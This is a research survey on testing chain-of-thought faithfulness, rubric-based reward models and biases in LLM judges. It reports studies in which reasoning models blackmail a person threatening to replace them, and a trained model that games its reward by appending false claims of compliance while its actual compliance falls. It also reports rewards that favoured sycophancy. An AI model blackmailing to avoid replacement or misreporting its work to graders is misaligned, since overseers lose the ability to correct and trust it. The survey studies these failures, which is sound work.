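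Models can also repeat a deleted idea later in their reasoning. In *Thought Branches* (2025), Macar, Bogdan and colleagues resample repeatedly until the idea stays out of the rest of the chain. They count the attempts this takes and measure the effect on the answer only in chains where the idea never reappears.

Macar and colleagues applied the method to four reasoning models in a test scenario where models sometimes blackmail a person who threatens to replace them. Some reasoning chains contained statements that the model's survival mattered more than ethics. These were easy to eliminate, usually within one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed the rate of blackmail. Sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect. The simpler resampling score had rated all kinds of sentence about equally. They suggest that the survival statements were mostly post-hoc rationalizations.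 The result fits this, but removing a stated motive from the text does not remove it from the model, whose instructions still contain the threat.

Handwritten edits have a further problem, because the model would probably never have written them. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern into the chains. Sentences written by hand or taken from other chains had almost no effect, and the models often ignored or quickly overrode them. Sentences with similar meaning that the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail entirely. An inserted mistake may therefore leave the answer unchanged because the model disregarded the edit, even if the answer depends on the reasoning.

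### When the model copies an answer it has already written

Suppose a chain of reasoning begins "The answer is 102" and continues with general remarks about multiplication. If a researcher changes 102 to 112 and lets the model finish, it will probably answer 112. The chain then passes the inserted-mistake test, though it gives no reason for the answer. Stating the answer early can also make a real calculation look unnecessary. If the chain goes on to calculate 7 × 6 = 42 and the researcher alters only that line, the model can still copy the 102 from the top.

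Lanham and colleagues reworded only the beginning of each chain of reasoning and had the model write the rest. They did this because the chains almost always stated the answer near the end, so paraphrasing a whole chain would have trivially preserved the answer.

A pure restatement could also pass the erasure test used by Tutek and colleagues, because training a model not to say that the answer is True may make it less likely to answer True. In one of their examples, erasing the step that stated the original answer lowered the probability of that answer.

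Early answers are common in some training data. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) counts a chain of thought as "answer-first" if it states the correct answer within its first 20%. In two comparisons, models trained on reasoning written with the answer in view produced answer-first chains on 48.7% and 45.2% of mathematics problems, compared with 36.5% and 35.8% for models trained on reasoning written without it. The models did not see the answers when they solved these problems, so they had learned to state them early from their training data. A short numerical answer can also appear early by coincidence, which may explain part of the high rate in both groups.

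To control for copying, a researcher can delete every stated answer from the reasoning, then alter a step in what remains and check whether the model's answer changes to match. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) finds stated answers in competition mathematics by searching for the exact number. For other questions, it uses a language model instructed to mark only complete, explicit answers and not to solve the problem itself. In the multiplication example, deleting "60 + 42 = 102" leaves 60 and 42, which the model still has to add. If the researcher then changes the 42 to 52 and the model answers 112, it cannot have copied that answer. In the empty chain, deleting "The answer is 102" leaves no relevant step to alter.

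*What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) applied this control to reasoning that a model reads before answering. Accuracy with the stripped reasoning was statistically indistinguishable from accuracy with the full text on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and on medical exam questions. Further controls removed words copied from the correct option, replaced them with words from a wrong one, or deleted references to the options. Together, the results suggest that copying was not the main reason the reasoning helped on those questions.

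Stripping statements of the answer from the reasoning works less well when the solver reaches the answer in parts. In ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, the solver works out which attributes belong to which house, and the answer is the completed grid. Each deduction fills in a cell, so removing everything that states part of the answer would also remove most of the reasoning.

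## Rubrics written from the preferred response

A researcher who suspects that a chain of thought contains its answer has to search the text or alter it. Rubrics are easier to check because a separate component writes them. If that component never received the responses, it can't have copied its criteria from the preferred one. Many rubric-based reward models do give it the responses, often deliberately, because comparing two responses can suggest criteria that the instruction alone would not.

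### From criteria to a verdict

Developers start with preference data, which consists of prompts, two responses to each, and a label showing which one people preferred. Suppose a prompt asks how much paracetamol an adult can safely take in a day. The rubric generator might write one criterion that the reply gives the correct maximum and another that it is easy to follow. A judge scores each response on these criteria, and a formula combines the scores into a total. Preference accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred response has the higher total.

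A pointwise judge scores each response alone. A pairwise judge reads both responses alongside the rubric and picks the better one, so neither response gets its own score.

The formula decides how much each criterion matters. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, present ReVeR, a pointwise model with two kinds of criteria. Hard rules are explicit requirements that a response either meets or doesn't. Principles are qualities such as clarity, which the judge scores from 0 to 100. The total is:

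S = (number of hard rules met) + (average principle score) / 101

The second term is always below 1, so a good style can't make up for a broken rule.

### Where the label can enter

The most direct way to write a rubric from the preferred response is to show the rubric's author both responses and which one people preferred. Liu and Wang describe how a large language model produced the rubrics in OpenRubrics, a public dataset, by contrasting the two responses and proposing criteria that distinguish them. A smaller model, Rubric-RM, then learned to write similar rubrics from the prompt alone. Liu and Wang argue that Rubric-RM may still inherit the bias of those comparisons, because its training examples came from them.

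*CDRRM* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes the contrast more systematic. A large model analyses each response on dimensions such as logical consistency and safety, and must quote the passages that support its analysis. It then writes a short rubric that explains the difference between the preferred and rejected responses. *CDRRM* keeps the rubric only if a judge using it picks the preferred response. The generator trained on these rubrics also reads both responses.

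An expert's reference answer can play the same role as a preferred response. Xu, Potje and colleagues (2026), in *SibylSense*, value a criterion r by how much better the expert's answer satisfies it than other candidate answers do:

Δ(r) = v(expert's answer, r) − average of v(candidate, r)

Here v is a judge's estimate of how well an answer meets the criterion. If the expert happens to open with a definition and the candidates don't, a criterion requiring an opening definition scores as well as one requiring an essential fact. To guard against overfitting to a weak set of candidates, SibylSense trains a model to satisfy the current criteria and uses that model's answers as the next candidates. Once those answers also open with a definition, the criterion no longer distinguishes them from the expert's answer.

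The preference label can also serve as a reward. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Rubric-ARM, whose rubric generator receives only the prompt. As in Rubric-RM, the generator first learns to imitate rubrics that another language model wrote by contrasting preferred and rejected responses. It then goes through reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 if its rubric leads the judge to the preferred response and 0 otherwise. Training alternates between the judge and the generator, keeping one fixed while the other is updated.

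This resembles the jointly trained selectors and predictors described earlier, which developed codes for the label. Those selectors had access to the input that determined the label, but Rubric-ARM's generator has no access to the responses, so it can't encode which one was preferred. It can only learn which kinds of criteria tend to favour preferred responses across the whole dataset.

### A criterion that fits one pair

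Suppose reply A to the paracetamol question gives the correct maximum of 4 grams and warns people with liver disease in its second sentence. Reply B gives 8 grams and no warning. People prefer A, and a generator given this preference writes the criterion "mentions liver disease in the second sentence". The table compares this criterion with one about the dose, and adds two new replies.

| Reply | Stated maximum | Mentions liver disease in the second sentence | Gives the correct maximum |
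|---|---|---|---|
| A, preferred | 4 g | Yes | Yes |
| B, rejected | 8 g | No | No |
| C, new | 4 g | No | Yes |
| D, new | 8 g | Yes | No |

Both criteria rank the original pair correctly, but on the new pair, the liver disease criterion ranks a dangerous reply above a correct one. An author who knows the winner can always find a criterion that selects it, because any two different texts differ in some way. A perfect result on the pair that inspired a rubric is therefore no evidence that the rubric is good.

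Comparing responses can also miss requirements. If neither A nor B mentions that many cold remedies contain paracetamol, comparing them won't suggest a criterion about it. Liu and Wang raise this objection for any requirement that the observed responses all meet or all violate.

Real examples are less crude. One prompt in the CDRRM experiments asked for an executive summary of a marketing agency's website. The preferred response was one complete paragraph, while the rejected one was long, full of headings and bullet points, and broke off mid-sentence. The two hard rules in CDRRM's rubric were that the summary must not break off mid-sentence and must not contain unrequested headings or bullet points. These rules are defensible, and they corrected a judge that had chosen the longer response without a rubric. But they are also a list of the rejected response's faults. Neither rule covers whether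 the summary describes the agency accurately, and the second would penalise a good summary for having a heading.

### Rubrics from the instruction alone

ReVeR's generator receives only the instruction. It reasons about what the user wants, which requirements are binding, and how a response could fail while looking relevant, then writes its hard rules and principles. It is prompted to omit or generalise any criterion that would not help judge unseen responses, or that very different good responses could not all meet. The criterion about the second sentence would fail both tests.

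ReVeR's judge can run short Python programs to check anything countable, such as a word limit or a forbidden word. One instruction asked for a college recommendation in which the letter p appeared at least 15 times. ReVeR's program counted 16 in one response and 13 in the other. Rubric-ARM's judge had the same rule but could not run code, and it preferred the response with 13.

Liu and Wang call their training method label-blind. The teacher, a larger model called DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote a rubric from each instruction and then judged the two responses in separate sessions, without access to the label or the competing response. Liu and Wang then consulted the label and kept an example only if the preferred response had the strictly higher score. Of 41,388 examples, 30,310 (73.2%) passed. About three-quarters of the examples that failed did so because the teacher scored the other response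 higher. Liu and Wang then trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on the examples that passed, both to write rubrics and to judge responses.

Liu and Wang then trained the generator by reinforcement learning, keeping the judge fixed. As in Rubric-ARM, the generator received a reward only when its rubric put the preferred response first, and it received nothing for a tie.

To assess the rubrics themselves, they used RubricBench, for which experts wrote criteria from the instruction alone. An automatic matcher checks whether a generated criterion means the same as an expert's. The agreement score (F1) combines the share of expert criteria that a generated rubric covers with the share of its own criteria that match an expert's. The table also gives preference accuracy, averaged over eleven benchmark subsets.

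| Model | Preference accuracy | Agreement with experts, chat | Agreement with experts, instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric-RM, 8B | 63.9 | 22.8 | 32.2 |
| Rubric-ARM, 8B | 66.3 | 23.6 | 34.9 |
| ReVeR before reinforcement learning | 68.1 | 32.1 | 46.3 |
| ReVeR after reinforcement learning | 69.1 | 27.0 | 38.1 |

ReVeR's lead over the other two models fits the idea that rubrics should come from the task, but other differences could contribute. ReVeR has a newer base model than Rubric-ARM, and its programs improve its accuracy. The experts worked from the instruction alone, as ReVeR does, so the benchmark favours ReVeR's approach. ReVeR's prompts also contain examples from RubricBench. Liu and Wang excluded these from the test, but the examples may still have brought ReVeR's wording closer to the experts'.

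### What training on preferences did to the criteria

The two ReVeR rows are easier to interpret because they share a judge and a starting point. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy by one point but lowered agreement with experts by five points on chat and eight on instruction following.

Liu and Wang attribute the drop to the treatment of ties. Two responses often meet the same hard rules, and a rubric that leaves them tied earns no reward. A principle scored from 0 to 100 nearly always separates them. Hard rules fell from 48.2% to 37.8% of the criteria on chat prompts, and from 66.1% to 52.5% on instruction-following prompts. The instruction-following rubrics stopped covering some expert criteria, such as whether a response was entirely in Spanish and whether a limerick had the right form. The rule about Spanish is essential to the task, but it earns nothing if both responses are in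 Spanish. On chat prompts, words such as "accurately", "practical" and "engaging" became more common.

The new principles separated responses but didn't reliably identify the better one. On instruction-following prompts, the share of pairs that principles decided rose from 35.0% to 43.1%. After the training, ReVeR was right on 77.1% of the pairs that hard rules decided, but did no better than guessing on those that principles decided (46.5%).

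Some of the drop in agreement may be noise from the matcher. For the prompt "how to drink water", the experts wanted a clear step-by-step structure. The matcher counted an earlier criterion about being organised and easy to follow as a match, but not a later one about being clear and organised enough to follow without specialised knowledge. The shift from rules to principles doesn't depend on the matcher. The gain in accuracy is also uncertain, because it comes from one training run and accuracy fell on four of the eleven subsets.

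### A model that certified its own compliance

Liu and Wang also used the reward models to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and tested the resulting models on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check. After online reinforcement learning with Rubric-ARM as the reward, 56 of the model's responses ended with an explicit claim to have followed the instructions. The base model produced one such response, and models trained with ReVeR produced at most two each.

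The model's actual compliance fell. Under strict checking, it met every instruction on 63.4% of prompts, down from 72.1%. On another benchmark it violated 63% of the capitalisation requirements, compared with 4% for the base model. The additions themselves caused much of the decline, because accuracy on IFEval rose by 12 points when the checker could ignore the first line, the last line and any bold or italic formatting. Meanwhile, the model's score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of chat quality, rose from 52.9 to 62.0, though most of that gain disappeared after adjusting for style.

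When a response claims to comply, it states the conclusion the judge is supposed to reach, and a judge that only reads may count the claim as evidence. The claim can't change a word count computed by a program. The judge's lack of tools is therefore a plausible cause of such claims, but not a sufficient one. Rubric-RM also lacks tools and also learned its rubrics from contrasts between responses, yet the model trained with it made only one such claim.

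ReVeR came to agree less with experts, but this did not clearly harm the models trained on its scores. With online reinforcement learning, they averaged 56.6 across all benchmarks using the original generator and 57.4 using the reinforced one. With DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse responses, they averaged 57.9 and 57.4, respectively. The base model averaged 53.9.

### Does filtering by label bring the label back?

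The input to ReVeR's generator contains no labels, but labels determine which of the teacher's rubrics it is trained on. Suppose that for some type of prompt the teacher writes a rubric about accuracy half the time and a rubric about detail the other half. If the accuracy rubric agrees with human labels on 60% of pairs and the detail rubric on 90%, the filter keeps 75% of the examples, and 60% of those use the detail rubric. The generator therefore learns to favour detail, and if people chose detailed answers only because they looked thorough, it inherits that bias.

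This effect is limited. Keeping a fraction p of the samples shifts their distribution by log₂(1/p) bits, measured as the KL divergence of the filtered samples from the unfiltered ones. With p = 0.732, the shift is 0.45 bits per example. That total covers the selection of prompts, responses, rubrics and verdicts together, so the shift in the rubrics alone can't be larger. Still, a model can learn a small bias if it is consistent across 30,310 examples.

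The filter also can't tailor a rubric to one pair. The teacher wrote each rubric once, before judging either response, and Liu and Wang did not let it try again when the scores contradicted the label. If a rubric passed, its scores had therefore predicted the label correctly. CDRRM applies a similar filter to rubrics whose author already knew the winner, so passing shows little more than that the author described the difference correctly.

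Passing the filter doesn't guarantee that the individual verdicts were sound. In 17.2% of the judging records that Liu and Wang kept, a program failed and the teacher had no chance to repair it, yet the totals still favoured the preferred response. Training a second student on all of the teacher's well-formed rubrics, regardless of the label, would show how much the filter changes the criteria.

Another option is to use preferences only to set the weights. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to turn Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 criteria, such as whether a response overstates its certainty. It then used AI rankings of responses to estimate weights for the 89 criteria most relevant to its experiments. Preferences still influence the reward, but a developer can see and change the weights. The fitted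 weights rewarded sycophancy, so Gaebler and colleagues changed them to penalise it, and the models they trained became much less sensitive to users' stated opinions.

### The case for looking at the answers

Someone writing criteria from an instruction can't foresee every way a response might fail, so it can be reasonable to add criteria after reading the response. *CriticGen* (Du, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to individual answers. Its generator reads a question and one answer, with no preference label, and writes criteria for that answer. A second model scores the answer on each criterion, explains the score, suggests a change and rewrites the answer.

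Human raters compared CriticGen's rubrics with a fixed checklist of nine criteria on 240 question-answer pairs. On a five-point scale, CriticGen's rubrics scored 3.97 for relevance, against 3.33 for the checklist, and 4.24 for coverage, against 4.03. This is good evidence against using one checklist for everything. It doesn't show that writing a good rubric requires access to the answer, because rubrics written from the question alone might also have scored higher than the checklist.

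In a separate test, Du and colleagues measured how much the names of the criteria changed between different answers to the same question. The average difference was 0.37 on a scale from 0 (identical vocabulary) to 1 (no words in common), compared with 0.09 between two rubrics written independently from the question alone. CriticGen's criteria clearly depend on the answer, but criteria that merely described the answer would also depend on it.

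If two answers are scored on different criteria, their scores aren't comparable, which is a serious problem for a reward model but not for feedback on a single draft. When GPT-5 scored answers before and after CriticGen's rewriting, 73.2% improved and 6.7% got worse. But GPT-5 scored both versions on the criterion that had guided the rewrite, so the result doesn't show whether that criterion was worth satisfying.

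CDRRM provides stronger evidence that contrast helps predict preferences. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, average accuracy on three benchmarks was 76.4% without a rubric, 79.0% with rubrics written in one step, and 85.8% with rubrics from the full contrastive method. The benchmark pairs were separate from the training pairs, so memorised descriptions of the preferred training responses can't explain the gain.

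Comparing the responses may raise accuracy by drawing attention to the differences that matter. Alternatively, the generator may first infer the winner from the responses and then write criteria to fit, as in the "predict-select-predict" systems described earlier, which would make the rubric a post-hoc rationalization. Applying each rubric to fresh responses to the same prompt would help to distinguish these explanations, since a criterion that captures a real requirement should still work on them.

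### Training the judge to reject a rubric

Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, accept that some rubrics will be bad and train the judge to recognise them. Their generator sees both responses but not the label. For each training pair, it writes 16 rubrics, and the researchers measure how strongly each one pushes a judge towards the preferred response:

m(r) = log p(preferred response | r) − log p(rejected response | r)

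A rubric counts as helpful if m is positive and higher than it would be without a rubric, and as misleading if m is negative and lower than it would be without one. The generator learns to produce the most helpful rubric and avoid the most misleading one. The judge learns to label a rubric as helpful or misleading before giving its verdict. If it labels the rubric misleading, the system discards the rubric and judges again without one.

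A bad rubric can make a judge less accurate than no rubric at all. On 300 difficult pairs, a Qwen3-8B judge was 61.0% accurate without a rubric, 74.7% with a good one and 49.3% with a bad one. The good rubrics' advantage is partly circular, however, because GPT-5, which sorted the rubrics into good and bad, was told to consider how well they distinguished the preferred response from the rejected one.

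When the proportion of low-quality rubrics rose from 10% to 90%, C2's accuracy fell from 76% to 70%, while an ordinary reasoning judge's fell from 73% to 52%. With its own rubrics, C2 averaged 78.5% on four benchmarks, compared with 74.7% for a judge trained on the same preferences without rubrics. A weaker base model, Tulu3-8B, benefited less from rejecting rubrics and sometimes seemed to discard useful ones.

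This protects the verdict better than it protects the explanation. A rubric that hints directly at the right response would score very well, because nothing in m(r) distinguishes it from one that gives sound reasons. At test time the generator isn't given the label, but it can still write its own guess into the criteria. Similarly, the judge has to recognise helpful rubrics, where "helpful" means pointing to the right winner, and the easiest way to do that may be to pick a winner first and check whether the rubric favours it.

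### Testing a criterion on invented responses

*Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds rubrics without using human preferences or the responses under review. The system starts with an empty rubric and proposes one criterion at a time. To test a criterion, a language model writes a response that meets it, then edits the response as little as possible so that it no longer does. Another model, the comparator, picks the better version.

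This comparison alone is too lenient, because the edit may damage the response in other ways. For a question about which of 21, 27 and 29 is prime, one proposed criterion required at least two separate reasoning steps. Removing the steps left an answer with no justification, so the comparator rated the version that met the criterion higher. The system therefore also writes a new response, the best it can produce that violates the criterion, and then edits it to meet the criterion. In this case, the new response was a one-step argument that only 29 is not divisible by 3. The comparator rated it and its edited version equally good, so the system rejected the criterion. The system keeps a criterion only if meeting it improves the response in both comparisons.

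Yang and colleagues had a language model add a plausible but harmful criterion to existing rubrics. DeepSeek-V4-Flash identified the better of two medical rubrics only 40% of the time by reading them, but 91% of the time by comparing responses that followed them.

The finished rubrics averaged 79.2% preference accuracy on nine test sets, compared with 71.1% for rubrics the same model wrote directly from the prompt. With only the first comparison, accuracy was 76.1%. Rubric-RM and Rubric-ARM reached 67.0% and 67.7%, but their generators are much smaller models, so those figures are weak evidence about the effect of learning from preferences.

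Since the system generates its own test responses, it can't fit a criterion to the winner of the pair it will later judge. But the criteria still depend on the comparator's overall preferences. If the comparator favours long answers, a criterion that demands length could pass both comparisons.

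## Judges that score the criteria to fit an overall verdict

Even a sound rubric explains a verdict only if the judge scores each criterion separately. Suppose a rubric for the paracetamol question has two criteria, the correct maximum dose and clear writing. Replies A and B are equally clear, but only A gives the right dose. A judge that already prefers A may give A 90 for clarity and B 60. The clarity scores then restate a preference that came from the dose, and a reader will think A won on two counts instead of one.

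Even when a program adds up the scores, the judge may have chosen them to reach a total it already had in mind.

Some systems have no criterion scores to inspect. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with each of five judges, which read a whole rubric and returned a single rating. All five judges used the same rubrics, but the resulting models scored between 0.296 and 0.339 on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, up from 0.257 before training. The choice of judge clearly affected the ratings, but single ratings don't show which criteria the judges disagreed about.

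### Halo and real correlation

Psychologists call it the halo effect when a general impression of a piece of work influences the scores for its separate qualities. Edward Thorndike described it in human raters in 1920. The effect undermines the purpose of a rubric. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric partly by its division into mutually independent criteria that a judge can check one by one.

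Students who argue well often write grammatically too, so even an accurate judge's scores for argument and grammar will tend to rise and fall together. Correlated scores are therefore not proof of halo. To detect halo, a researcher has to estimate the scores each essay should receive and then look for a pattern in how the judge's scores differ from those estimates.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, did this with a many-facet Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing. It predicts each score from the overall quality of the essay, the severity of the judge and the difficulty of the criterion. If judge j gives essay i a score x on criterion c, the standardised residual is:

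z_ijc = (x_ijc − expected score) / (expected standard deviation)

The judge's residual halo is the correlation between these residuals, averaged over all pairs of criteria c and d:

Halo_j = average over pairs (c, d) of corr( z_ijc, z_ijd ) across essays

Suppose the model predicts 120 points for both argument and grammar on two essays, but a judge gives the first essay 160 for both and the second 80 for both. The judge's residuals on the two criteria are correlated, which raises its halo score. If they were unrelated, the score would be near zero.

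The method can miss a halo effect or report one that isn't there. If a fluent opening paragraph leads every judge to raise all of an essay's scores, the model attributes the increase to the essay's quality and misses the halo. If only one judge notices that an essay misreads the question, and lowers several scores for good reason, the method counts this as halo.

### An audit of twelve essay judges

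Sunkavalli's main data were 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Twelve language models scored each essay on five competencies, giving all five scores in one reply. The raw correlation between competencies averaged between 0.48 and 0.79, depending on the judge. Residual halo averaged 0.264 and ranged from 0.15 for two versions of Claude Sonnet to 0.49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite.

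Sunkavalli first compared the judges with trained human raters who had scored two sets of English essays on several traits. The raters' residual halo was between 0.00 and 0.07 on one set and 0.26 on the other. The judges' average exceeded the pooled human figure of 0.148 by slightly more than the preregistered margin of 0.10. But the judges and the humans had scored different essays, in different languages, on different criteria.

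Sunkavalli therefore had eleven of the judges score the same English essays on the same traits, analysed their scores together with the humans', and found the opposite result.

| Essays | Judges' residual halo | Two trained raters |
|---|---|---|
| ASAP set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36, median 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| ASAP set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58, median 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No judge exceeded the more halo-prone human on either set. Sunkavalli treats this check as superseding the earlier comparison, but considers the question unresolved.

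That caution is justified, because the figures for the same human raters rose sharply when the judges were added to the analysis. This is probably because eleven of the thirteen raters were now language models, so the estimate of each essay's quality mostly reflected their opinions. If both humans rated an essay higher than the models did, the analysis would record halo in both humans, but it would miss any halo common to all the models. The check may therefore be biased in favour of the models.

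The audit also can't show that the judges fitted their scores to a verdict. The judges never stated an overall verdict, since the total was the sum of the five scores. Residual halo would appear if they scored from a general impression, but also if their first score influenced the next four.

### Scoring one criterion at a time

One remedy is to ask about each criterion in a separate call, so that the judge has not just scored argument when it scores grammar. Sunkavalli tried this with six of the cheaper judges. Residual halo fell for five of them, and the median fell from 0.31 to 0.16. Scoring the competencies together evidently caused much of the halo. The rest may remain because the judge still reads the whole essay each time and could form the same impression.

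It is less clear that separate calls make scores more accurate. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, had three recent language models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, score 5,003 pairs of a response and a criterion. The judges scored one criterion per call in some runs and the whole rubric in a single call in others. The main conclusions were the same either way, including that the judges agreed with one another more than with human ratings on all seven sets of responses with graded scales. Separate calls cost up to about 1.8 times as much.

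Rao and Callison-Burch were comparing language models with cheaper classifiers, so they measured accuracy and did not test for halo. Accuracy could also be a poor guide to halo, because the human ratings may contain it too. They found a correlation of 0.94 between ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness in HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated assistant replies. Correct replies are usually more helpful, but a correlation this high suggests that the raters hardly distinguished the two. A judge that did distinguish them might agree less with the ratings.

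In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) compared scoring each trait separately and combining the results with asking for a single overall score. The separate scores agreed better with human scores in 11 of 16 combinations of dataset and judge, but worse in three of the four combinations that used summaries. Separate calls are therefore justified more by making the scores informative than by making the total more accurate.

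### Predicting the verdict from the criterion alone

The halo effect comes from the response as a whole. A judge could also be influenced by a criterion's wording, regardless of what the response says. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* by training classifiers to predict a judge's verdicts from the criteria alone.

Most of the data came from HealthBench, for which clinicians wrote criteria for particular conversations. Four language models wrote replies, and a judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, decided whether each reply met each criterion. The classifier was given only the criterion and predicted the judge's verdict. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on "met" and "not met" verdicts, was between 80% and 88%, where guessing gives 50%. Plain accuracy would be misleading because always guessing the more common verdict is right 76% to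 89% of the time. Classifiers also beat chance on ResearchRubrics, a set of criteria for answers to research questions.

Criteria that the judge marked as not met were longer on average and more often contained words such as "not" and "fails". This could mean that negative wording pushes the judge towards a negative verdict.

But a judge's verdicts can be predictable from the criteria because some criteria are harder to meet than others. Most replies to a patient will recommend seeing a doctor, but far fewer will ask about kidney disease before suggesting a dose. The missing comparison is a classifier trained to predict clinicians' verdicts on the same replies from the criteria. If the clinicians' verdicts were equally predictable, the judge's predictability would not be a sign of a fault.

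### Reversing the response or the criterion

Bagaria and colleagues recognised this objection and ran two further experiments that compare each case with its reversal. In one, they kept the conversation and criterion fixed, and had Mistral-7B write one response that met the criterion and another that violated it. A reliable judge should mark the first "met" and the second "not met", which happened in 37.7% of 493 pairs.

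| Response written to meet the criterion | Response written to violate it | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Met | Not met | 186 (37.7%) |
| Not met | Met | 88 (17.8%) |
| Met | Met | 107 (21.7%) |
| Not met | Not met | 112 (22.7%) |

The full table suggests that the judge is unreliable more than prejudiced. If the criterion alone determined the verdict, both responses in a pair would always get the same verdict. They did in 44% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips. The judge was right about 59% of the responses written to meet the criterion and 60% of those written to violate it, so their content affected its verdicts, but only weakly.

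The 88 reversals in the wrong direction are also hard to explain by the criterion, because it was the same for both responses. The judge may have misread the responses, or Mistral-7B may not have written what it was asked to. Bagaria and colleagues inspected the pairs by hand but acknowledge that errors in the responses may have contributed.

In the other experiment, they kept the response fixed and reversed the meaning of the criterion. They used 1,000 conversations with replies by Gemma and Llama models.

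| Verdicts on the original and reversed criterion | Gemma's replies | Llama's replies |
|---|---|---|
| One met, the other not | 16.8% | 32.2% |
| Both met | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| Neither met | 82.4% | 64.7% |

Bagaria and colleagues conclude that the judge is insensitive to changes in the criterion. But the same verdict on a criterion and its opposite can be correct, because a reply can fail both. For example, a reply that never mentions food fails a criterion that requires advice to take a medicine with food, and also fails the reversed criterion, which requires advice to take it on an empty stomach. Only a strict negation, such as "does not advise taking it with food", has to reverse the verdict.

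The counts fit this explanation. When the judge had marked the original criterion as met, reversing the criterion changed the verdict at least 84% of the time for Gemma's replies and 69% for Llama's. Almost all the unchanged verdicts were "not met" both times. A judge that generally tends to answer "not met" would produce the same pattern, so the published counts can't separate the two explanations.

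The judge is also a small model from 2024. Bagaria and colleagues say that model capacity is not the problem, but they used only one judge, so they have no evidence from a stronger one. Current judges still make many mistakes on this material. The three that Rao and Callison-Burch tested matched the human verdict on 70% to 80% of their HealthBench sample. Those figures don't show whether the wording of the criteria caused the errors. Repeating the response reversal with a current judge, on pairs that clinicians have checked, would be a fairer test.

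### Labels that should not change the verdict

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, leave the texts alone and change the labels attached to them. Their approach resembles the hint tests on written reasoning, but the output is a verdict on two summaries of a document. They call a judge cue-invariant if an irrelevant label changes neither its verdict nor, on average, the measurable properties of its explanation. For the verdict, this means:

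P(verdict | texts, label) = P(verdict | texts)

In the main experiments, the same language model wrote both summaries, so they were about equally good. When two people compared 100 pairs, they called 94 and 92 of them ties. Five judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters then compared 1,000 pairs under different conditions:

- In the blind condition, the summaries had no labels.
- In the "true" condition, labels said that summary 1 came from a language model and summary 2 from an older summarisation program.
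- In the flipped condition, the labels were the other way round.
- In the placebo condition, the summaries carried credible-looking badges with no useful information.

Tapwal and colleagues measure a label's effect by comparing each outcome's share with its share in the blind condition. If L is the increase in verdicts for the summary the label favours, O the increase for the other summary and T the increase in ties, with decreases counted as zero, their anchoring score is:

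Anchoring = L / (L + O + T)

This ratio measures the direction of the shift but not its size. A judge scores 1 whether it moves from 50% to 51% in favour of the labelled summary or from 50% to 100%. The verdicts themselves are more informative. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of verdicts for summary 1, for summary 2 and for a tie, averaged over the five judges.

| Instructions to the judge | Blind | "True" labels | Flipped labels | Placebo |
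|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give a verdict and explain it | 51 / 49 / 0 | 92 / 8 / 0 | 86 / 14 / 0 | 76 / 24 / 0 |
| Consider four criteria, then decide | 14 / 9 / 76 | 79 / 7 / 14 | 78 / 8 / 14 | 58 / 26 / 16 |
| Record evidence, then score, then decide | 5 / 5 / 89 | 6 / 5 / 89 | 6 / 6 / 89 | 6 / 6 / 89 |

Labels strongly affected verdicts under the first two sets of instructions. The criteria (accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency) helped the judges recognise ties without labels, but adding labels eliminated most of those ties. A reader of such a verdict would see an assessment on four criteria and no sign that a label had influenced it.

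It is much less certain that the judges followed the content of the labels. Flipping the labels should have moved a judge that favours language models to summary 2, yet most verdicts still went to summary 1. Tapwal and colleagues say in one place that the judges shifted away from the misleading label and in another that they followed it. The presence of any label may instead have made these judges favour summary 1. The placebo results don't settle this, because four judges moved towards summary 1 and Qwen2.5-7B moved strongly towards summary 2.

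The labels also seem to matter mainly when the two summaries differ. When the summaries were word-for-word identical, the judges declared a tie at least 97.6% of the time despite the labels.

Tapwal and colleagues next looked at cases where the verdict stayed the same and asked whether the explanation had changed. They turned each explanation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated:

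Drift = (1 − cosine similarity) / 2

Drift was between about 0.75 and 0.81 for every judge. The paper interprets this as substantial rewriting, which would suggest that the judge adapts its reasons to the label even when the verdict doesn't need them. But 0.5 on this scale means that two texts are unrelated, so 0.75 is implausibly high for two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries. The paper also doesn't measure how much an explanation changes after a trivial change to the prompt.

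They also checked whether each explanation was closer in meaning to a description of the favoured label or the other label. About 43% of Mistral-7B's explanations were closer to the favoured label's description, compared with 25% to 35% of Llama's and at most 10% of the other judges'. These percentages can't show a shift towards the label without the same figure for blind explanations. The evidence that labels change verdicts is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they change the stated reasons.

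### Fixing the evidence before the scores

The last row of the table shows Proof-Before-Preference, the remedy that Tapwal and colleagues propose. The judge first writes notes on each criterion, quoting supporting passages, without giving scores or a verdict. The system then locks the notes. The judge assigns scores from 0 to 5 using only those notes, and the scores determine the verdict.

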